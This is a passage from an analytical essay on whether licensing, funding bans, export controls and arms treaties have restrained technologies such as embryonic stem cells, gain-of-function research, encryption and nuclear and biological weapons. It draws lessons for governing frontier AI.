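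The suspension of Cruise did little to restrain driverless cars in general, because its rival Waymo kept its permits. Waymo was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023, more than 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in early 2026. Some of Cruise's former passengers and engineers may have helped it grow. California's regulators had removed the company they trusted least and left the technology alone, as a licensing system aimed at safety is supposed to do. A government that wanted to slow the whole industry would have had to suspend both companies.

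### Why companies obeyed

None of these regulators had to search hard for large-scale violations. A reactor takes years to build and needs a connection to the power grid, people on the ground can hear a supersonic aircraft, and a driverless taxi picks up passengers on public streets. Embryo research is much easier to hide because it needs only a small laboratory, so the HFEA relies on universities, funders and journals, which would refuse to deal with an unlicensed scientist. That works for researchers who want careers and recognition, but it would work less well for someone who wanted neither.

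A regulator has more power when it can block a product than when it can only observe the work behind it. A drug company may spend ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug before it earns anything, and it can't sell the drug without FDA approval, so it has a strong reason to provide the evidence the agency asks for. Cruise had a similar reason to cooperate with its regulators, because it could make money only by carrying passengers on public roads. Embryo research usually produces knowledge rather than a product, so a regulator has no approval to withhold and the law has to forbid the research itself.

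Companies also obeyed because they could not replace the market they stood to lose. The United States is the world's largest market for medicines, so European and Asian companies design their trials to satisfy the FDA. The FAA had no authority over the factories that built Concorde, but it could reduce the aircraft's value by closing American airspace to supersonic flight. Cruise could have continued in Texas, where the rules were looser, but it had built its business around San Francisco and needed the trust of officials elsewhere.

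The timing of a regulator's demands also mattered. Drug companies know before a trial what the FDA will want to see, and British embryo researchers have worked under the same 14-day limit since 1990. American utilities, however, had to change reactors they had already half built with borrowed money. Companies and researchers can plan around a strict rule if it stays the same, but changing rules can make a project too risky to start, even if the regulator would eventually have approved it.

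Frontier AI shares some of these features, since its largest sites are easy to spot and its developers need paying customers in rich countries. But an AI developer can use a model internally without releasing it, whereas a drug maker gains nothing from a drug until patients can take it. People who propose licensing for AI therefore have to decide whether to require a licence before training, as Britain's embryo law requires one before an experiment.

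## Whether restricted research stops or moves elsewhere

The companies in these licensing cases could not easily replace the customers, roads or airspace that regulators controlled, but many scientists need only money, a laboratory and permission, which another funder or country may offer. Outsiders can check whether restricted civilian research has moved because civilian scientists, unlike governments doing weapons research, publish their results and say where they work.

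### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. But extracting them destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise that let federal money pay for research on lines of cells that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. Private donors, companies and states could still fund both. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, making them poorly suited to treating patients.

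In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured how the policy affected American research. They counted how often American and foreign authors cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, since scientists who build on a discovery usually cite it. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. That field also began to grow rapidly in 1998 after an American discovery, but the policy did not affect it. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields, so scientists who gave up stem cell research were unlikely to distort the comparison.

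After the policy, American research on embryonic stem cells was 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007, and in 2007 alone it was no longer statistically significant.

Private money closed much of the gap. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, for example, opened in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep its restricted research physically separate from anything with federal funding. Foreign partners helped too. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell much further behind. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so only in December 2005.

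Furman and colleagues compared American output with foreign output, so work that moved abroad counts twice in the shortfall, which therefore doesn't measure how much research the world lost. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have written 100 papers, and the policy shifted 20 of the American papers abroad. The Americans would write 80 and the foreigners 120, a gap of one third, although the total had not changed. Part of the gap may also have had another cause. It was already 51% in 2001, but Bush did not announce the policy until August of that year, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early gap to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but work on some of the papers published in 2001 must have begun before the election.

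Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe American shortfall in those years would barely change the total for the decade.

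Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries with tighter rules, including Germany, France and Japan. Such countries typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal instead of just refusing to fund some of it. Scientists in the ten countries contributed to 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, or about 200 papers. A 25% share would have been about 460. Legal bans therefore seem to have reduced research at home far more than a limit on federal funding did.

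Countries with looser rules gained from American reluctance over embryonic stem cell research. They had 54% of the papers in that field, compared with 37% of those on RNA interference. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil said this reluctance had given their countries an opening. Research also moved within the United States, towards states that funded it. California alone accounted for 30% of American papers.

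The American limits on embryonic stem cell research probably delayed the country's scientists by a few years and the world's progress by less. By the time President Obama lifted them in 2009, researchers had learned to turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells that behave much like embryonic ones, so the dispute over using embryos mattered less than in 2001.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

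In 2012 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published experiments in which they made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. People call such work gain-of-function research. Its supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while its critics fear that an infected laboratory worker could start one.

After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States paused funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The U.S. Government (2014) said that it had stopped work under contracts but that the pause was voluntary for existing grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Officials planned to spend 12 months on a new policy, but the pause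 lasted more than three years.

Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH director Francis Collins later put the number of paused studies at 21 and said that 10 of them eventually got funding through exemptions. Some exemptions came quickly. GBH's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland had permission by December 2014 to continue experiments with MERS in mice.

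Fouchier worked in a country that the American rule did not bind, but he had American funding, and the NIH sent him stop-work orders. When the pause ended in December 2017, he was hoping to resubmit proposals that it had put on hold. Kawaoka had spent part of the pause studying mutations in a system without live virus and now planned to test them in real viruses, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Both men seem to have postponed at least some experiments instead of finding another funder. Scientists would be likely to wait if their work needed expensive, secure laboratories and they thought the money would come back soon. But these were only two researchers, and others may have chosen differently.

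The reach of a narrow rule depends heavily on who interprets it, and some work continued because officials decided that the pause did not cover it. In 2016 NIH staff questioned coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, was funding with American money. They concluded that the pause did not apply, relying largely on the group's own assurances, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against such research.

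President Trump took a much broader approach in May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". He signed it the day before a stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. Officials took more than 14 months to do so.

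In the meantime, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for such research in countries of concern and those without adequate oversight, and suspend all other projects that met the definition. It soon suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. At least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research. The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus, but the order applied to any dangerous germ. Its definition included making germs resistant to drugs, which researchers sometimes do to learn how resistance arises. The wider definition left fewer gaps, but it also covered basic research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year.

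The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work on a germ or toxin if the work could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of any of seven results. These include making the agent more harmful or more contagious, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce such a result, an independent panel must first review it. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which would total $1 billion for a university that gets $200 million a year.

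Enforcement was still incomplete in early December 2026. The policy gave agencies until October to create the review panel, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The suspensions that began in 2025 continue until the panel and the agencies' guidance are in place.

The policy does not forbid privately funded research, and its drafters say that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all of it. But universities that receive federal money must report such work each year, which makes it harder for them to continue restricted research with private money, as Harvard did with stem cells. A company without federal money is only encouraged to follow similar rules, although it might lose out on later grants if it ignores them. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt.

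The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Unlike the 2014 pause, the ban has no planned end, so scientists who want to do this work have more reason to look for money abroad, though it is too early to tell how many will.

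### Cloned and edited babies

Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, including Britain, which outlawed it in 2001. The UN General Assembly condemned human cloning in a non-binding declaration in 2005, but 34 countries voted against it, partly because it also seemed to condemn cloning embryos for research. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although several states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says any attempt needs its approval.

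A few people looked for somewhere to clone a child. Around 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori and an American colleague, Panayiotis Zavos, said they would do so in an unnamed country. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence.

No cloned person is known to exist, but the difficulty of the procedure may explain this as well as the law does. In 2018 a Shanghai team announced the first monkeys cloned from body cells, having transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers to get two live births. Few women would volunteer for something similar. Demand is also low, since most infertile couples can have a child through ordinary fertility treatment. Nearly all scientists opposed reproductive cloning, so an offshore clinic would have struggled to hire anyone able to improve the technique. Technical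 difficulty, low demand and professional disapproval all discouraged cloning alongside the bans, so we cannot tell from this case what the bans would have achieved alone.

Embryo editing is technically easier, as He Jiankui showed before a Chinese court sent him to prison. Most countries with rules on embryo editing forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, such trials cannot legally begin without FDA review, which Congress has barred since 2015.

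In 2025 journalists reported that three American start-ups were interested in editing embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive (Undark (2026) describes all three). At least two of them looked abroad:

- Bootstrap Bio considered starting trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it might avoid American rules. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, by a group that opposes heritable editing, takes this from a Bloomberg report.
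- Preventive has looked at places including the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, an article in a University of Southern California magazine. Its investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics in March 2026. Both blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a *WIRED* article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has already started another company, according to the center's *Q&A*.

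These companies show that a ban at home can send people looking for a permissive country, but even there they would need investors, skilled embryologists and parents willing to take the risk. The bans may have contributed to the companies' money problems, because a company that cannot operate in the United States is worth less to investors. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease also have the legal alternative of testing several embryos and implanting a healthy one.

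### Encryption software

American controls on encryption failed more clearly than any of these rules. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 20th century, armies and spies were its main users, and the United States put it on the same export list as weapons. Exporters of encryption software needed a licence from the State Department. By the early 1990s, the government routinely approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

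In August 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message from an exported version of the Netscape web browser by trying keys on about 120 computers. The exported version used 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. The American version used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

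In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program for strong encryption called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), and an acquaintance helped put it on the internet. It soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann faced three years of worry and legal work, but the government could not recall the copies already distributed, and the publicity probably encouraged more people to download the program.

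The rules also treated the same text differently depending on how it was stored. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption code could leave the country but a disk with the same code could not. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program.

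Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He challenged the rules in court in 1995. The next year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that the government could not require a licence to publish it unless the licensing process had proper safeguards. An appeals court panel agreed in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

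Commercial demand probably did more than the courts to defeat the controls. Once people began to shop and bank online, ordinary companies needed strong encryption, and foreign customers did not want a version that a student could break. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 1999 RSA, a leading American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Australia to sell strong encryption written by local programmers. The American rules were moving sales and jobs abroad, and people who wanted encryption could still get it.

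The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the ordinary export list. Companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Later that year the government dropped the key-recovery condition. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few countries under sanctions. Publishers of open source code only had to notify the government.

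US export controls delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, but had little effect on experts or on anyone determined to get it. Many people outside the United States used weak encryption for years because it came with their software. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which allowed attackers to trick browsers into using them.

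### What predicts displacement

Four features seem to explain much of the difference between these cases: whether the work needs scarce equipment, whether it depends on public money, whether scientists support the limits, and how easily others can copy the result. The ratings below are rough, and five cases are too few to show which feature matters most.

| Technology | Scarce equipment | Public money | Scientists support limits | Easy to copy | Result |
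|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Some | Important at first | No | Fairly | Short US delay, some work moved |
| More dangerous pathogens | Yes | Essential for many | Divided | Fairly, once published | Delay, little sign of movement by 2017 |
| Human cloning | Some | Little | Yes | No | No known birth |
| Embryo editing | Little | Little | Mostly | Fairly | Few births, companies looked abroad |
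| Encryption | None | None | No | Very | Controls failed |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Little | Divided | Existing models only | Disputed |

Frontier AI looks easiest to restrain when judged by its equipment, which makes development slow to move but does not tie it to one place. Zimmermann needed only a personal computer, while a leading AI developer needs an enormous data centre. A company with enough time and money could build a similar site in another country if it could import the chips. People disagree about how soon algorithmic progress will let developers manage with much less equipment.

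Public money gives governments much less control over AI than over virus research. The NIH could halt an experiment in the Netherlands because it funded the work, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so a funding ban like the one in 2001 would hardly affect it. This could change if governments took over the most advanced work, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, but a government that had spent trillions of dollars on AI would probably not want to stop.

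AI researchers are more divided than scientists were about cloning. Some employees of leading companies signed the 2026 letter asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown, but most did not, and those who signed did not necessarily want one immediately. This division matters because research can move elsewhere only if people are willing to do it there. An offshore AI laboratory could probably recruit many researchers, while an offshore cloning clinic could find hardly any respectable scientists. However, some AI researchers would help the government restrict their field, whereas almost no cryptographers wanted it to succeed in restricting encryption in the 1990s.

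How much copying undermines a restriction depends on what the government wants to stop. If it wants to keep people from using a model whose weights are already public, it faces much the same problem as the officials who investigated Zimmermann. An American law against publishing weights might also face a challenge like Bernstein's, and courts have not settled whether a file of numbers that no person can read counts as speech. If the government wants to prevent the next, more capable model, the comparison with encryption is weaker. PGP's code was the whole product, but someone with the code for training a frontier model would still need the chips, data and skill to use it. How much protection those requirements provide depends on how quickly the methods spread and how cheap training becomes.

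## Whether states give up weapons they want

Governments tried to restrain other people's work on stem cells and encryption, but a government that gives up a weapon has to restrain itself. It decides whether to build the weapon, pays for it and would be the one to use it, so no higher authority can refuse it a licence or a grant. Other states can only offer it something in return, threaten it or watch what it does.

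### How many states gave up the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to Maas, states have undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Many of these states only considered building nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017) finds in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* that 31 countries at least explored the idea, 17 launched a programme and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. Of the 21 countries that stopped short of a bomb, 14 never had a programme to give up. Ten of the 17 that launched one (59%) succeeded, and only South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) writes that more than thirty states started programmes, which makes restraint look more common than it was among states that seriously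 tried.

Levite's *Never Say Never Again* attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons mostly to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged states to hold back. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb and risks losing that protection if it builds one. Cost also mattered. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions.

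Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An essay on the history website Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", since France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the non-proliferation regime discourages new programmes but makes existing ones less likely to end. One possible reason is that only very determined states start a programme in defiance of it.

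Even civilian nuclear power can help discourage a state from building nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a state with a power programme is more likely to be caught if it also works on a bomb, and that sanctions would hurt it more.

Several of these pressures combined in South Korea. In 1970 the United States decided to withdraw about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. President Park Chung-hee came to doubt that the Americans would defend his country and began a secret nuclear weapons programme, according to *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified records. South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The South Korean ambassador called it a "devastating" point when an American official said the plant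 could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The United States worked with both of South Korea's other nuclear suppliers. France was willing to see its deal with South Korea cancelled if the French company got its costs back, and Canada would sell a reactor only if South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea joined in April 1975, ended the French negotiations in January 1976 and suspended its whole nuclear weapons programme that December, although some activity continued, according to Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* adds that Park accepted the American terms after President Ford promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. Some scholars think Park was using the programme to bargain, which would mean he had been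 willing to trade it away.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs before giving them up. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs. Stumpf was an official describing his own government's decisions, and his account is hard to check because the government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online.

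South Africa mines uranium, and by 1969 its scientists had found their own way to enrich it, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1971 construction of a pilot plant began, and a minister approved research into nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which the United States had also been developing. The head of government approved a full development programme and a test site in 1974. Stumpf says the aim officially changed to a weapon only in about 1977. But *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites earlier dates for the weapons programme, 1973 from an American intelligence report and 1974 from former president F.W. de Klerk.

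South Africa's government felt increasingly threatened in the 1970s. Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique, Cuban troops arrived in Angola, and apartheid left South Africa without reliable allies or arms suppliers. In August 1977 the superpowers discovered its nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, apparently with satellites. Under heavy pressure from them, South Africa abandoned the site but not the bomb. Its strategy from 1978 was to keep others uncertain about whether it had the bomb, then to tell countries such as the United States in secret if an invasion threatened. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapon or test it.

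South Africa's nuclear weapons programme was small and slow. The pilot plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, but an accident in 1979 interrupted production until July 1981. From 1982 the country completed less than one bomb a year. Stumpf puts the total cost at under 680 million rand, about $200 million when he wrote, and concludes that neither money nor technology will stop a reasonably advanced industrial country from building a bomb.

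Stumpf also thinks American sanctions backfired. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and kept the money South Africa had already paid. It later blocked fuel for a power station. In Stumpf's view, the Americans lost the little influence they had and pushed South Africa towards a bomb. The sanctions may have hardened the government's resolve, but they cannot have started the programme if de Klerk's date is right.

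By the end of the 1980s the Cubans had agreed to leave Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a plan to dismantle the bombs. The enrichment plant closed in February 1990, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Stumpf explains that the bombs had become useless and that joining the treaty would help end the country's isolation. The government also destroyed the documents, which suggests that it wanted to keep a future government from rebuilding the weapons. Either way, South Africa gave up the bomb when its leaders stopped wanting it. Outside pressure had kept the country from testing a bomb but had not kept it from building them.

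### What nuclear inspectors can measure

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material, much as an auditor does with money. For each site, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock).

The result should be zero, apart from measurement error. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the agency backs up these accounts with cameras, tamper-evident seals, and routine and special inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds environmental sampling and satellite images.

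Measurement error matters most at big plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors who relied on the accounts alone could miss ten bombs' worth, so the cameras and seals are essential.

The agency had a similar problem in South Africa, where more than 270 cylinders of waste from the enrichment plant contained far more uranium-235 in total than the bombs did, and nobody had measured the amount precisely. Inspectors spent 21 months comparing operating records with the declared stocks before they were satisfied. When they arrived in November 1991, they did not know that South Africa had built bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. The treaty did not require South Africa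 to tell them. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reports that they became suspicious when they found about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. De Klerk announced the programme only in March 1993, and the agency confirmed that year that South Africa had dismantled it.

Inspectors have done worse when a state hid whole facilities. Before the 1991 Gulf War they regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on enrichment in places they weren't checking, including other buildings at the complex that held the declared material. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places.

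Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish the violations they find. The agency can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of five nuclear powers can veto action. In 1992, inspectors discovered that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses Iran to show that decades can pass between the discovery of a violation and any consequences.

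### Secret from birth

The United States also tried to control the knowledge behind the bomb. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 version still in force, restrict all data on the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their materials unless the government has released them. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The law makes no exception for private citizens, so on the government's reading a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could not legally publish it.

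*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, tested the rule in 1979. It planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and factory tours. In March a federal judge forbade publication, fearing that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war.

During the six-month ban, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a similar design in a letter to a senator. After a local newspaper printed the letter in September, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional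 right to free speech.

The rule worked better on Silex Systems, a private Australian firm that wanted to cooperate. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified details of a laser method the firm had developed for enriching uranium. Silex hoped to use the method in the United States, so it had good reason to comply, whereas Morland and Hansen wanted nothing from the government.

Officials can also misjudge which facts would help a rival. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the US Army published an official report on the atomic bomb in August 1945, six days after the attack on Hiroshima. The head of the bomb project supported its release, thinking it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

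No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article. Anyone who tried would still have needed uranium or plutonium for the ordinary atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb. Controls on those materials kept working after efforts to keep the idea secret had failed.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons are hard to police because making them requires no material as easy to track as enriched uranium. A state can grow germs from a tiny sample in the same tanks that make vaccines, and can destroy the evidence before anyone comes to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

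The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain took formal responsibility for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet leadership expanded its own biological weapons programme soon after signing. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business while developing weapons. At its height the whole programme, including military laboratories, may have employed 60,000 people or more. Its scientists worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime year, according to Ken Alibek, who once ran it.

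In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991, but their hosts had removed much of the evidence and denied everything. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to the programme. Western scientists later mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

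The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years, and defectors did far more to expose the violations than outside monitoring did. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

The convention may still have had some effect. Most of its members are not suspected of having biological weapons, although the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes. But many states may never have wanted them. The United States gave up its own in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

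Comparing the two treaties suggests that agreements work better when inspectors have something to measure. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, because the nuclear treaty also had the support of American alliances and both superpowers, which wanted to keep the bomb from others. Neither treaty forced a superpower to give up a weapon it considered vital.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons. Its officials first considered a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. The report proposed that a UN authority own all the world's uranium and similar materials and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity, though countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would have a great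 advantage if the system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, made it tougher. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment and could not veto it. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would surrender its bombs only later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had nothing to bargain with except secrecy about its uranium and scientific progress. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs first, within three months. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

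Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Whichever side moved first would have taken a risk, and neither trusted the other. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them more of the Soviet Union than Stalin could accept. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Still, the United States had seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier.

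Writers on AI draw different lessons from this. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single monopoly, since the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, stresses in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity.

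### Whether AI is more like uranium or germs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One concludes that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. By that reasoning, China would be unlikely to accept limits on AI while it is behind.

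Many of the works in the review discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of those also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies do most AI development, progress is fast, and governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Another work points out that Soviet spies stole secrets from Los Alamos despite its security, so a leading AI project should not count on secrecy to give it time for safety research.

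Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are reasonable grounds for studying nuclear history, but they do not show whether restraint would work for AI. Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it may under-represent people who think the comparison is worthless.

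The main dispute is about what inspectors could measure. During the Cold War, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell one type of Soviet missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test to reveal a dangerous system before it does harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a halt is verifiable because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Both claims could be true, since inspectors might be able to see that someone is training a very large model without being able to tell what it can do, just as the IAEA could count South Africa's uranium without knowing about its bombs.

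AI therefore resembles uranium while a developer is training a frontier model, since training takes scarce equipment, but the finished model resembles germs because its weights are easy to copy. Even during training, chips are in some ways harder to control than uranium. They give off no radiation and have far more civilian uses. An inspector in a data centre might also see the secrets of many companies and perhaps of the armed forces, whereas a nuclear inspector learns little about a country's other forces or industries.

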